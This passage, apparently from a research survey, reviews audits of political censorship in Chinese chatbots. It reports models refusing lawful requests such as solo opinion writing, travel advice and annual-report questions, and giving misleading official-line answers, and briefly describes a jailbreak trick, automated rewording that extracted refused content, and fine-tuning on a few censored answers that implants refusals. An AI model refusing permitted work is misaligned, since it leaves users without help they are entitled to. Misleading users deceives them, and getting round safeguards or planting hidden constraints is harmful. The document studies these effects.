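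The study's other measure puts a tighter limit on how much the AWS copy could have censored. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the distance to the other models' answers. DeepSeek's own service scored 0.056 and the AWS copy 0.029, while the six remaining models ranged from 0.026 to 0.029. If a quarter of the AWS copy's answers had resembled those of DeepSeek's service, the copy would have scored roughly 0.033, higher than any of the six. It therefore probably censored at most some of the questions, far fewer than 90 percent.

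The remaining possibility is that the teams' copies were set up differently. Hosts use different system prompts, message formats and text-generation settings. R1's censored answers nearly always lacked the usual reasoning, so a setting that affects whether the model reasons first could greatly change the censorship rate without any change to the weights. This is plausible, but neither paper tests it. Testing it would require running both sets of questions on the AWS copy and on a local copy, with the same settings and scoring.

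Until then, censorship by a copy run without DeepSeek's filter is better evidence of where the constraint is than normal answers are, because it shows that the weights can produce the behaviour under some settings. Normal answers show that the behaviour also depends on something besides the weights, but the weights could still contain the constraint. Finding a constraint in the weights does not show which stage of training produced it.

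### What passes to other products

A foreign product built on downloaded weights inherits the constraints in those weights but not the developer's filter, so an audit of the Chinese app doesn't reliably show how the product behaves. The app may block questions that the product answers, and the product's maker may have added its own filter, as *DeepSeek-R1* recommends to anyone offering R1 as a service.

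Constraints pass less reliably to models that learn only from another model's answers, a process called distillation. DeepSeek trained its six small R1 models on about 800,000 samples. When Naseh and colleagues asked these models their 10,030 questions, each model censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of them. Most of these cases concerned Tiananmen, and the researchers suggest that the training samples included some censored answers.

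Very few such answers may be enough to make a model censor. In a separate experiment, the team trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. It then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With only ten censored answers, the rate was 82 percent, or 98.5 percent if all ten used the same refusal sentence. Censorship also increased on other sensitive subjects, while mathematics and science test scores barely fell. A buyer who checked only those scores would not notice the constraint.

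The Qwen model was Chinese and may have been easy to push in this direction, but *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* reports a similar experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers trained it on a mixture of answers from Claude and from DeepSeek's service. The model's answers moved further from those of other models as DeepSeek's share of the mixture increased, and the researchers could detect the change after a single pass through the data. DeepSeek's answers came from the full service, including any filter around it. A developer who trains on answers from a filtered chatbot can therefore turn the filter's refusals into a constraint in the new model's weights.

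## How far Chinese developers refuse the same questions

Two models can refuse political questions equally often without refusing the same ones. Most audits, including Pan and Xu's, publish only a refusal rate for each model. Pan and Xu's study is still the best place to start, because they asked nine models the same 145 questions.

In 2023 the researchers tested three Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot) and four American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2). In 2025 they added DeepSeek and GPT-4o. They aimed to ask each model every question in 100 separate conversations, but could not complete that many with Ernie Bot. They also tried several temperatures, which control how random a model's output is, but this made little difference. DeepSeek, for example, refused 36.5 percent of the time at both settings.

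Each of the 145 questions has the form "Please tell me about" a person, event, law or institution. Of these, 74 come from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. Another 57 come from Human Rights Watch reports, and 14 from events that King and colleagues had found censored on social media. The topics range from Tank Man to a 2013 protest in a village in Xiamen. Sovereignty, mostly meaning Taiwan and Hong Kong, is the subject of 36 questions, and democratic movements are the subject of only 12. A model's overall refusal rate therefore depends much more on its answers about Taiwan and Hong Kong than on its answers about Tiananmen.

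### Refusal, length and accuracy

These are the results for questions in Chinese, averaged over temperatures:

| Model | Refused | Average length, in characters | Completely inaccurate | Inaccurate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 172 | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 272 | 22% | 35% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 182 | 18% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 422 | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 2 "uncensored" | 3% | 319 | Not scored | Not scored |
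| GPT-4 | 2% | 382 | 10% | 11% |
| Llama 2 | 1% | 315 | Not scored | Not scored |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 516 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 981 | 8% | 8% |

Pan and Xu call an answer completely inaccurate if it fails to convey the key parts of the correct one. They evidently did not count refusals as inaccurate, since BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time and was inaccurate only 8 percent of the time. Because a model that seldom answers has few chances to be wrong, BaiChuan looks more accurate than GPT-4 on this measure. The last column therefore divides inaccurate answers by the number of answers each model gave. On that basis, DeepSeek was wrong about a third of the time, while ChatGLM did as well as GPT-4.

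Answer length is also a weaker sign of censorship than it appears, because refusals are short and frequent refusals lower the average. With refusals excluded, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 405 characters, slightly more than GPT-4's 386. Ernie Bot's were still short, at about 247.

Of the three measures, only refusal separates all the Chinese models from all the others. The Chinese models' refusal rates still differ from one another by as much as 50 percentage points, while those of ChatGLM and the "uncensored" Llama 2 differ by only about seven. In Pan and Xu's regression, differences between the language models account for about 30 percent of the variation in refusal rates across models and questions, but only 4 percent of the variation in inaccuracy.

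### Tests of other explanations

The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This suggests that censored Chinese-language text is not the main reason for the refusals, because we would then expect far more refusals in Chinese than in English.

However, the Chinese and English questions do not always match. According to the supplement to Pan and Xu, the Chinese version of one question asks about the "June Fourth incident", while the English version asks about the Tiananmen "protests and massacre". Another asks in Chinese about "online commentators" and in English about the "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people paid to post in the government's favour. If harsher wording provokes refusals, it would have raised the English refusal rates and made the gap between the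 languages look smaller than it is. Models also apply what they learn in one language to another, so asking in English does not remove the influence of Chinese text.

Pan and Xu also tested 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as China's domestic violence law, the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and Mao Zedong. They chose the questions by their own judgement and checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on them. The gap between Chinese and American models was much narrower on these questions, which is evidence against general weakness or caution as the explanation. Answer lengths were also similar, except that GPT-4o still wrote far more than any other model.

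The headline rates include these 30 questions, so they understate how often Chinese models refuse the sensitive ones. If BaiChuan refused none of the 30, for example, it must have refused 76 percent of the other 115.

This test is better at ruling out model weakness and general caution as explanations for the refusals than at ruling out missing training text. The text that Chinese censors have removed is mostly about sensitive subjects, so a model trained on what remains would also do worst on those subjects. The two groups of questions also differ in ways other than sensitivity. The less-sensitive group includes 12 of the 17 questions about leaders and policies but none about ethnic issues or democratic movements. Many of the sensitive questions concern obscure people and local protests, and Pan and Xu's keyword rule counts "I do not know" as a refusal.

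Separate tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make it hard to argue that Chinese developers are simply more cautious about everything. CAISI tests Chinese models on dangerous requests as well as on politics. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. Earlier, CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safety training, compared with 8 percent for American models. Pan and Xu did not test these Chinese models.

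Finally, Pan and Xu cite ChatGLM, which predated the 2023 rules and refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. Non-Chinese models from before and after the rules took effect hardly differed in how often they refused. But ChatGLM is a single early model that originated at a university, and the three later models came from other developers.

The authors conclude only that regulation may be an important factor and warn that an observational study of one version of each model "does not establish a causal linkage".

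### Similar rates and shared questions

Pan and Xu's refusal rates are compatible with almost any overlap between the questions BaiChuan and DeepSeek refuse. BaiChuan's refusals are equivalent to always refusing about 87 of the 145 questions, and DeepSeek's to always refusing about 53. These total 140, fewer than 145, so the two models could have refused entirely different questions. BaiChuan could also have refused every question that DeepSeek did.

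To measure overlap, an auditor needs the results for each question. Suppose model A refuses 40 of 100 questions, model B refuses 30, and they have 25 refusals in common:

| | B refuses | B answers |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 25 | 15 |
| A answers | 5 | 55 |

If the two models' refusals were unrelated, chance would predict 12 shared refusals (0.40 × 0.30 × 100). The actual number is about twice that. The Jaccard similarity is

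J = 25 / (40 + 30 − 25) = 0.56

With 12 shared refusals it would have been 12/58, or 0.21. Cohen's kappa, the statistic that allows for chance agreement between human coders, also gives credit for the 55 questions that both models answer. They agree on 80 of the 100 questions, and chance predicts agreement on 54 (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.54), so

κ = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57

Neither the Jaccard similarity nor kappa could reach 1, because A refuses more questions than B. Even if A refused every question that B did, the Jaccard similarity would be 0.75 and kappa 0.78. Two models that each refused 30 questions, with only nine in common, would have identical refusal rates but a kappa of zero.

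Real models don't always give the same answer, so it is better to use each question's refusal rate than to sort questions into "refused" and "answered". A weighted version of the Jaccard similarity does this:

J = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' refusal rates on question i. If A refuses three questions 100, 60 and 0 percent of the time, and B refuses them 80, 0 and 20 percent of the time, the similarity is 80/180, or 0.44. Pan and Xu's repeated conversations suit this calculation well. Their data are in the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, but neither their article nor its supplement reports the overlap.

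Similar refusal rates can hide differences in which topics a model refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked DeepSeek from July to September 2025 and found refusal rates of 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese. On China-sensitive topics, its refusals in English most often concerned free speech, liberalism and the persecution of intellectuals. The persecution of intellectuals was also a leading topic in Chinese, but the others were suffering under communist rule and the anti-corruption purge.

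Overlap is even harder to judge from pooled figures. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), working for the ratings company NewsGuard, tested five Chinese chatbots on false claims that Beijing promotes and found that they failed to give accurate information 60 percent of the time. All five would fail together on about 8 percent of the claims (0.6⁵) if each failed independently at that rate, but on 60 percent if they all failed on the same claims.

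### Why the comparison needs models from outside China

The questions that two Chinese models both refuse may be ones that nearly every model refuses. Suppose an American model, C, refuses 20 of the 100 questions in the worked example, and all 20 are among the 25 that A and B both refuse. A's kappa with C is then 0.55, almost the same as its kappa with B. B's kappa with C is 0.74, so B's refusals are closer to the American model's than to A's.

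Removing those 20 questions leaves 80, of which A refuses 20 and B refuses 10. They share five refusals, compared with the 2.5 expected by chance, and their kappa falls from 0.57 to 0.20. If their refusals were unrelated, they would still share at least five about 6 percent of the time, so the evidence for a specifically Chinese pattern is now weak.

This can happen with real questions. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused most of an older set of prompts about the Communist Party, so Naseh and colleagues screened their own questions with American models. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged Chinese sensitive topics more than any other category, usually for violence. Questions about massacres and self-immolation involve violence as well as being politically sensitive. Pan and Xu's questions largely avoid this problem, since every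 American model they tested refused less than 3 percent of them.

Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, found by accident that models from two Chinese developers refused questions about the same company, the Chinese liquor maker Kweichow Moutai. He asked 20 models 2,967 routine questions about annual reports, such as a company's total revenue. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions, all about Moutai, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused eight questions about it. No model from outside China refused any of these questions.

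Two developers are unlikely to have singled out the same company by chance from the 495 annual reports in the test. But the three DeepSeek models come from one developer, so their agreement counts as one observation. Kimi's refusals also disappeared when Spörer accessed the model another way, so they probably came from a service filter. The Jaccard similarity could be at most 0.63, if all five questions DeepSeek refused were among the eight Kimi refused.

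### Which subjects the Chinese models share

Pan and Xu rank topics by how often the models refused them, but do not list any question that all four Chinese models always refused. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues, protests and association, religion, sovereignty and freedom of expression. It refused few questions about historical events or about leaders and policies. The other Chinese models followed much the same order.

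The similar order of topics makes it unlikely that the models refused completely different questions. It also fits what King and colleagues found on social media, where censors cared more about collective action than about policy. But the models may still have refused different questions within each topic. For example, two models could each refuse half of the questions on ethnic issues, one refusing those about Tibet and the other those about Xinjiang.

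The low rate for leaders contrasts with results from DeepSeek's website, which usually blocked the model's answers about who leads China. Pan and Xu used APIs and asked models to tell them about Xi Jinping, which a model can do by repeating his official biography. The website's filter, the wording of the question or both could explain the difference.

DeepSeek also refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suggest it refused because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao. A refusal like this is unlikely to come from a list that every company shares.

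In 2025, Reporters Without Borders put over 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, and found stronger agreement among them on some subjects. It set each account's location to New York and the language to simplified Chinese. None of the chatbots gave any information about the life of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate. When asked to compare China's political system with Western ones, all three praised China's "whole-process people's democracy", the Party's term, as superior.

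A count of refusals would miss the answer in Pan and Xu's study in which a Chinese model called Liu a Japanese scientist. It would also miss two chatbot answers about the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang that protect the official position without refusing the question. Qwen described the camps as "education and vocational training centres", and Ernie dismissed the reports as rumours manufactured by hostile forces.

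The amount of overlap depends on what an auditor counts. When Reporters Without Borders asked three chatbots about its own press-freedom ranking, only DeepSeek refused, so counting refusals would show no agreement between it and the other two. All three would agree if the auditor counted every answer that avoided the criticism or defended against it. This broader count is closer to what Chinese law requires.

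The group concluded that the chatbots differed only slightly. Its report supports this conclusion for the subjects it describes, but gives no counts and includes no chatbot from outside China. DeepSeek refused most often, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer and sometimes misleading answers.

### How much companies differ on Taiwan

Taiwan's status should be one of the safest places to look for agreement, because every Chinese compliance department knows the official position. In February 2026, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* put ten prompts about Taiwan to 17 models, in Traditional Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, avoid phrases such as "inalienable part" of China and not evade the question. These are some of the scores out of ten:

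| Model | Country | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | China | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | China | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 5 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2 | China | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 4 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | United States | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 10 | 10 |

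The six Chinese models passed 25 percent of the time in Chinese and 17 percent in English, compared with 81 and 88 percent for the ten American models. But one of the Chinese models, MiniMax, had the same scores as the American Grok 3 and did better than France's Mistral. DeepSeek's two models also differed considerably from each other when the questions were in Chinese.

Qwen3 Max and R1 failed all ten questions in both languages, so their Jaccard similarity is 1. This is weak evidence that the two models are restricted on the same topics, because two models that fail every question must agree. Kappa is undefined here, since expected agreement is also 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. To find out whether the two models fail on the same questions more generally, an auditor would need easier questions that they sometimes pass.

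The author, Ju-Chun Ko, is a member of Taiwan's legislature. He scored the answers himself, with a second reviewer for ambiguous cases. To pass, a model must take a position that China's government rejects and many other governments avoid. A model that carefully described the dispute without taking a side could fail, which may explain some of the low scores among models from outside China.

Ko also argues that Chinese developers deliberately train their models to promote Beijing's position to English speakers, because several of the models did worse in English. The data offer little support for this, since MiniMax did slightly better in English and two models scored zero in both languages. The main evidence is from DeepSeek Chat, which passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English and none in English that it failed in Chinese. Ko's test gives a p-value of 0.046, but it relies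 on an approximation that works poorly with so few questions. The exact two-sided test gives 2 × 0.5⁴, or 0.125.

### Differences between versions and languages

CAISI has tested several Chinese models with the same questions, so its results are useful for comparing versions. In September 2025 it reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as four American models. But the results it published that December for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came from a larger set of questions, so the scores from the two reports are not comparable.

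The later score is the average percentage of Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, but 7 percent in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Someone who tested Kimi only in English would have found it much more open than a user in China would. Reporters Without Borders got almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese from the three chatbots it tested. The effect of language evidently varies between models, so an overlap measured in one language may not hold in another.

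CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, ahead of both the original R1 and DeepSeek V3.1. DeepSeek released all three in the same year under the same Interim Measures, so a change in the law probably doesn't explain the difference, although the company could have changed how it complied.

Unless CAISI treats refusals separately, its score could make a model that refused every question look less censored than one that answered them all and sometimes gave the official line, because a simple refusal contains no talking points. CAISI also has a stake in the comparison. The US government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". According to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025), a State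 Department official said the government might publish similar tests to raise awareness of ideological bias.

Three more recent CAISI evaluations give no score for political censorship. The tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May (CAISI, 2026), covered capability and cost. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 added security and safeguards. The joint British and American study of Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) covered only hacking ability.

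Other evidence from 2026 shows wide differences between current models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused most of Aleph Alpha's questions, according to Jarvis AI, while GLM-5.3 Flash readily told Ozerov that China violates human rights. Ablove and colleagues found that service filters also differ.

Together, the audits give much stronger evidence that Chinese developers treat the same subjects as sensitive than that their models refuse the same questions. Vague rules and question banks written separately by each developer should produce this pattern. Shared training text could also produce it, if developers differ in how they train their models to handle what they learned from that text.

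## Matched requests and timing as tests of whether the law is the cause

Comparing models by developer origin cannot isolate the effect of the law, but comparing one model's responses to different requests avoids part of the problem. Liu and colleagues gave each of ten models sets of requests that differed only in the place they concerned, then counted the refusals.

### The same request in three places

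Four of the ten models were American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four were Chinese (ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were small open-weight models. Each request came from "an ordinary citizen" who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful. In one, the citizen wanted to organise a strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan to oppose the Chinese government's minimum-wage policy. A second version moved the strike to Lyon and Marseille and named the French government, and a third used the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale.

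The researchers varied collective-action potential by asking for help either with organising other people or with something the citizen would write alone, such as an opinion piece. The citizen either supported or opposed the policy. Combining three places, two activities, two attitudes and 18 policy topics gave 216 political requests. Another 12 requests concerned non-political activities such as blood drives.

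In English, the Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of the same requests set abroad and 28.5 percent of those set in invented towns. The last two rates are close enough to show that the models were not simply reacting to place names. AI reviewers labelled the answers. Human coders checked a sample of 480 and found a similar gap, 77 percent against 22 percent.

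Asking for help with organising raised the refusal rate by 27 points, from 33 to 60 percent. Opposing the government raised it by 15. Even when the citizen supported the government, the models refused 54 percent of requests to organise and 24 percent of requests to write. This resembles the 2013 finding that Chinese censors cared more about collective action than about criticism, but the averages hide large differences between companies:

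| Model | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | China gap, in points | Effect of organising, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | 38 | 49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58 | 42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 74 | 19 |
| Average of the four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 23 | 15 |

DeepSeek refused organising and solo writing about equally often, so it does not fit the 2013 pattern. Doubao seems to fit best, but it refused 71 of the 72 requests set in China, so organising could hardly raise the refusal rate there. Nearly all of its 49-point effect must therefore come from requests set in foreign and invented places. If these refusals tracked threats to the Chinese state, organising should matter most in requests set in China.

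The models also refused harmless requests more often, by 8 points, when asked to help organise a blood drive or similar event instead of writing about one. The effect was about 19 points larger for political requests. That difference is statistically significant if the 18 topics are treated as the sample (p = 0.037) but not if the four models are (p = 0.26), so it is weak evidence about Chinese models in general. The China gap is much better supported, since all four models show it and it passes the stricter test.

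### American models have a China gap too

The American models refused 23 percent of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere. The published rates imply that nearly all of these refusals concerned organising. Of the four models' 67 refusals, 66 were of requests set in China and 65 were of requests about organising, so at least 64 were of requests that were both. That is about 44 percent of the 144 requests to organise something in China. The models refused about two-thirds of requests to organise against the Chinese government.

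Chinese law is an unlikely reason for these refusals. Organising a protest in China can lead to prison, and safety training may discourage a model from helping users put themselves in danger.

American models don't generally avoid criticizing China. In *InfoOps Bench*, Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of requests based on factual claims critical of China, but only 70 percent of those based on benign claims. The result comes from a newer Claude and a different task, but it suggests that the gap in American models has more to do with organising than with China as a subject.

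The Chinese models differ most clearly from the American ones on solo writing. The Chinese models refused 248 of the 288 requests set in China. Only 144 of those requests were about organising, so the models must have refused at least 104 of the 144 writing requests, or 72 percent. The American models refused at most two. Concern for the user's safety explains this difference less well, particularly when the citizen wants to write in support of the government.

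### A smaller gap in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. The effect of organising was almost the same, at about 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to 18.

Part of the reason is that the models changed how they withheld help. In Chinese, 23 percent of political answers were deflections, which gave heavily qualified or partial help, compared with 2 percent in English. The researchers already counted answers that only sent the user to official channels as refusals. Counting deflections as failures to help too widens the Chinese-language gap to 32 points, which accounts for about a third of the difference between the languages.

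The models may also have refused more requests about foreign countries when the user wrote in Chinese. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes this in DeepSeek's R1-0528. When asked in English about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard, the model answered in detail, but in Chinese it replied that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States.

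A simple legal explanation would predict at least as large a gap in Chinese, the main language of the public that the rules protect. The gap is smaller in Chinese, but this does not refute the explanation, because a cautious company might restrict foreign politics in Chinese as well. It does mean that the 62-point figure does not measure how strictly a model applies Chinese law.

### Why the comparison by origin failed

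Liu and colleagues also tried to compare models by developer origin. They matched 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections and planning coups, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity. If Chinese developers were especially strict about politics, the difference in refusal rates between Chinese and American models should be larger for the political requests.

| Model | Political refused | Non-political refused | Difference, in points |
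|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 94.8% | −34.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 100.0% | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 98.2% | −10.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 84.2% | −63.5 |
| Doubao | 96.6% | 100.0% | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 100.0% | −20.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 100.0% | −12.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 100.0% | −8.6 |

The differences average −11.2 points for the Chinese models and −29.6 for the American ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives an interaction of 18.4 points.

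To find out whether chance could produce a figure this large, the researchers used a randomisation test. If origin had nothing to do with the models' behaviour, the labels "Chinese" and "American" would be arbitrary, and any four of the eight models could have carried the Chinese label. The number of ways to choose four is

C(8, 4) = 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

The test calculates the interaction for all 70 labellings, and the p-value is the share whose result is at least as far from zero as that of the true labelling. Liu and colleagues report p = 0.243, or 17 of the 70. A recount from the rounded figures in the table gives 18, or 0.257, which is still about a quarter of the labellings.

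With eight models, p can never fall below 1/70, or 0.014, because the true labelling is always included in the count. If the test considers differences in either direction, the minimum is 2/70, or 0.029, because swapping all the labels gives a difference of the same size. Only an almost perfect separation between the groups could therefore be statistically significant.

Two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, produced nearly the whole interaction. Without them, the American average is −10.3 and the interaction falls to −0.9. There are also only 15 possible labellings of the six models, so p could not have been below 0.067.

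More models would solve the statistical problem, since ten from each country would allow 184,756 ways to assign the country labels. But a very small p-value would still show only that refusals are associated with country of origin, because the test treats the labels as if they had been assigned at random. The political requests are also a poor test for state-mandated constraints, because most developers in any country would want a model to refuse to help plan a coup.

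### What matching rules out and leaves open

Matched requests can test several explanations that a comparison by origin cannot. A model that is cautious about strikes in general should also refuse to help with one in Lyon. A model that is too weak to plan a petition should fail for Canada as well as for China. Earlier comparisons were less tightly controlled. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from elsewhere, but the models refused some questions because they did not recognise the person.

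Liu and colleagues also tested whether the Chinese models refused criticism because they mistook it for organising. The models had refused 42 percent of requests to write something critical of a government. When asked only to classify such requests, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled the solo writing 95 percent of the time as not mobilising anyone. Doubao refused even to classify requests to organise political activity in China in 61 of 72 attempts, but it never refused to classify those for blood drives and similar events.

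In a separate test with 144 requests about authoritarian politics, software reworded the requests that models had refused in English. It eventually obtained the content for 74.5 percent of the Chinese models' refusals and 41 percent of the American models'. The Chinese models could therefore produce most of what they had refused, at least in that test, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for those refusals.

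Each of the three main causes can still produce a China gap. A company may have trained its model to refuse because the law requires it. The model may have learned from official Chinese text that petitioners should use official channels, and from news reports that protesters in China go to prison. Safety training on other dangerous requests may have made the model refuse requests about protests in China too. The experiment cannot separate these causes because it changes only the request, not the law, the training text or the developer's choices. It also cannot separate the model's own refusals from blocks by the company's filtering software, because the researchers counted both as refusals.

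### Using the date of a rule

An auditor cannot suspend Chinese law for one developer, but can compare models released before and after the law changes. Choosing which change to study is hard because there are almost no models to test from before the most important rule, the Interim Measures of 2023. Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba released their first products open to the public in August 2023, the month the Measures took effect, and Moonshot's Kimi followed in October, according to Ablove and colleagues. ChatGLM, which was released earlier, is a rare exception.

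The national standard that took effect in November 2025 is more promising, because the main companies had models from before and after that date. Its new requirement was that question banks cover every language a service supports. An auditor could therefore ask earlier and later models the same questions about sensitive Chinese subjects in a language such as French, and check whether refusals rose. Comparing listed topics with unlisted ones would not isolate what changed, because the standard's list of 31 risks was not new.

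Other things changed at the same time, so the auditor needs two comparisons: with developers that the rule does not cover, and with less-sensitive topics. Economists call the combination a triple difference. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) recommends it for cases in which one or two comparisons would give a misleading answer. If Δ is the refusal rate after the rule minus the rate before it, then

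triple difference = (Δ Chinese, sensitive − Δ Chinese, less-sensitive) − (Δ other, sensitive − Δ other, less-sensitive)

The following numbers are invented:

| Developers | Topics | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Sensitive | 30% | 55% | +25 |
| Chinese | Less-sensitive | 5% | 13% | +8 |
| Other | Sensitive | 6% | 10% | +4 |
| Other | Less-sensitive | 3% | 4% | +1 |

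The triple difference is (25 − 8) − (4 − 1), or 14 points. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 25 points to the rule. Subtracting 8 removes the Chinese developers' growing caution about everything to do with China. Subtracting 3 (4 − 1) removes a trend that developers elsewhere shared on sensitive topics.

The 14 points measure the rule's effect only if, without the rule, the gap in refusal rates between sensitive and less-sensitive topics would have grown by 3 points among Chinese developers, as it did among the others. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (2025) explains that the four refusal rates need not follow parallel paths. But *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) warns that the estimate stays biased if the sources of drift differ between the comparisons. For example, if Chinese developers had also begun training on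 answers from a stricter model, and this alone raised refusal rates on sensitive topics by 6 points, the rule would have caused only 8 of the 14 points.

### Where the assumptions are likely to fail

**Companies act before a rule takes effect.** DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped to write the 2025 standard, so they knew its requirements in advance. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues) describes a similar case from 2024, when leading Chinese companies publicly pledged to carry out safety tests that the regulator was still drafting. If half of a 14-point effect had already happened when the auditor took the "before" measurement, the auditor would estimate the effect at only 7 points.

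Research on other laws has also had trouble using timing to identify a cause. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) measured posting before and after a bill passed and a large website closed. Posting began to deviate from its expected trend before the bill passed, while another country was also enforcing a new law, so the researchers could not tie the change to one date. A chatbot auditor could compare models from before a rule's first draft with models from well after the final rule, but a longer interval leaves more time for other changes.

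**New versions change many things at once.** The closest thing to a before-and-after series comes from SpeechMap.ai, a non-profit that asked successive DeepSeek models 50 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects. China Media Project reports that, in Chinese, the share of complete answers fell from 52 percent for V3 in December 2024 to 30 percent for the original R1 in January 2025, and to 2 percent, or one question, for R1-0528 that May. The Interim Measures applied throughout this period.

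China Media Project attributes the tightening to DeepSeek's success. The company's founder met China's premier in January and attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping in February, and by the end of that month 72 local governments were adapting its models. This could explain the last drop, but the first, from 52 to 30 percent, came earlier, with R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Unlike V3, R1 was also trained to reason before it answers. But R1-0528 was slightly more open than R1 in English, so a general change in training would not easily explain why it became so much stricter in Chinese.

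The series has no comparison group, but it shows how much a model's answers can change without a new law. An auditor who found a 20-point rise after the 2025 standard should check whether equally large rises occurred on dates when no rule changed. The starting point also matters. An auditor who used R1-0528 as the "before" model and asked these questions in Chinese would have found almost no complete answers, leaving little room to measure a further decline.

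Release dates are also a poor guide to when a company made its decisions. A model released shortly after a rule takes effect may have completed most of its training beforehand.

Companies retire closed models, and an auditor who did not record their answers cannot collect them later. Open weights remain available, but without the filters that users encountered. Closures can also distort the averages. If one service refuses 20 percent of questions and another refuses 60 percent, their average is 40 percent. If regulators shut the first, the average rises to 60 percent although neither service has changed its answers. Ablove and colleagues cite reports that regulators ordered unapproved AI sites to close in July 2023, so closures could have distorted even the earliest comparisons.

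**The rule may affect the comparison topics.** CEIAS points out that a model can pass China's test for excessive refusals while still refusing harmless questions close to the forbidden subjects. In the invented example, if the rule caused 5 points of the 8-point rise in refusals on less-sensitive topics, its effect on sensitive topics would be 19 points. Subtracting all 8 points would understate that effect. Questions unrelated to China would be safer from such spillover, but would no longer control for a developer's general caution about the country.

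**Developers outside China also change their models for reasons unrelated to Chinese law.** In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, GPT-4.1 refused 4.9 percent of requests to repeat encyclopedia text on sensitive Chinese subjects, while GPT-5 refused 0.4 percent. OpenAI had deliberately reduced refusals in the newer model. If refusals on other subjects fell by less, a triple-difference estimate using these models as the comparison group would count some of OpenAI's change as an effect of Chinese law.

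Regular monitoring helps with several of these problems. In that study, the models received the same 3,121 encyclopedia pages every two weeks from July to September 2025. DeepSeek switched between answering and refusing on only seven pages in English and three in Chinese, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. When a model is this stable, a jump in refusals at the date of a new rule would stand out.

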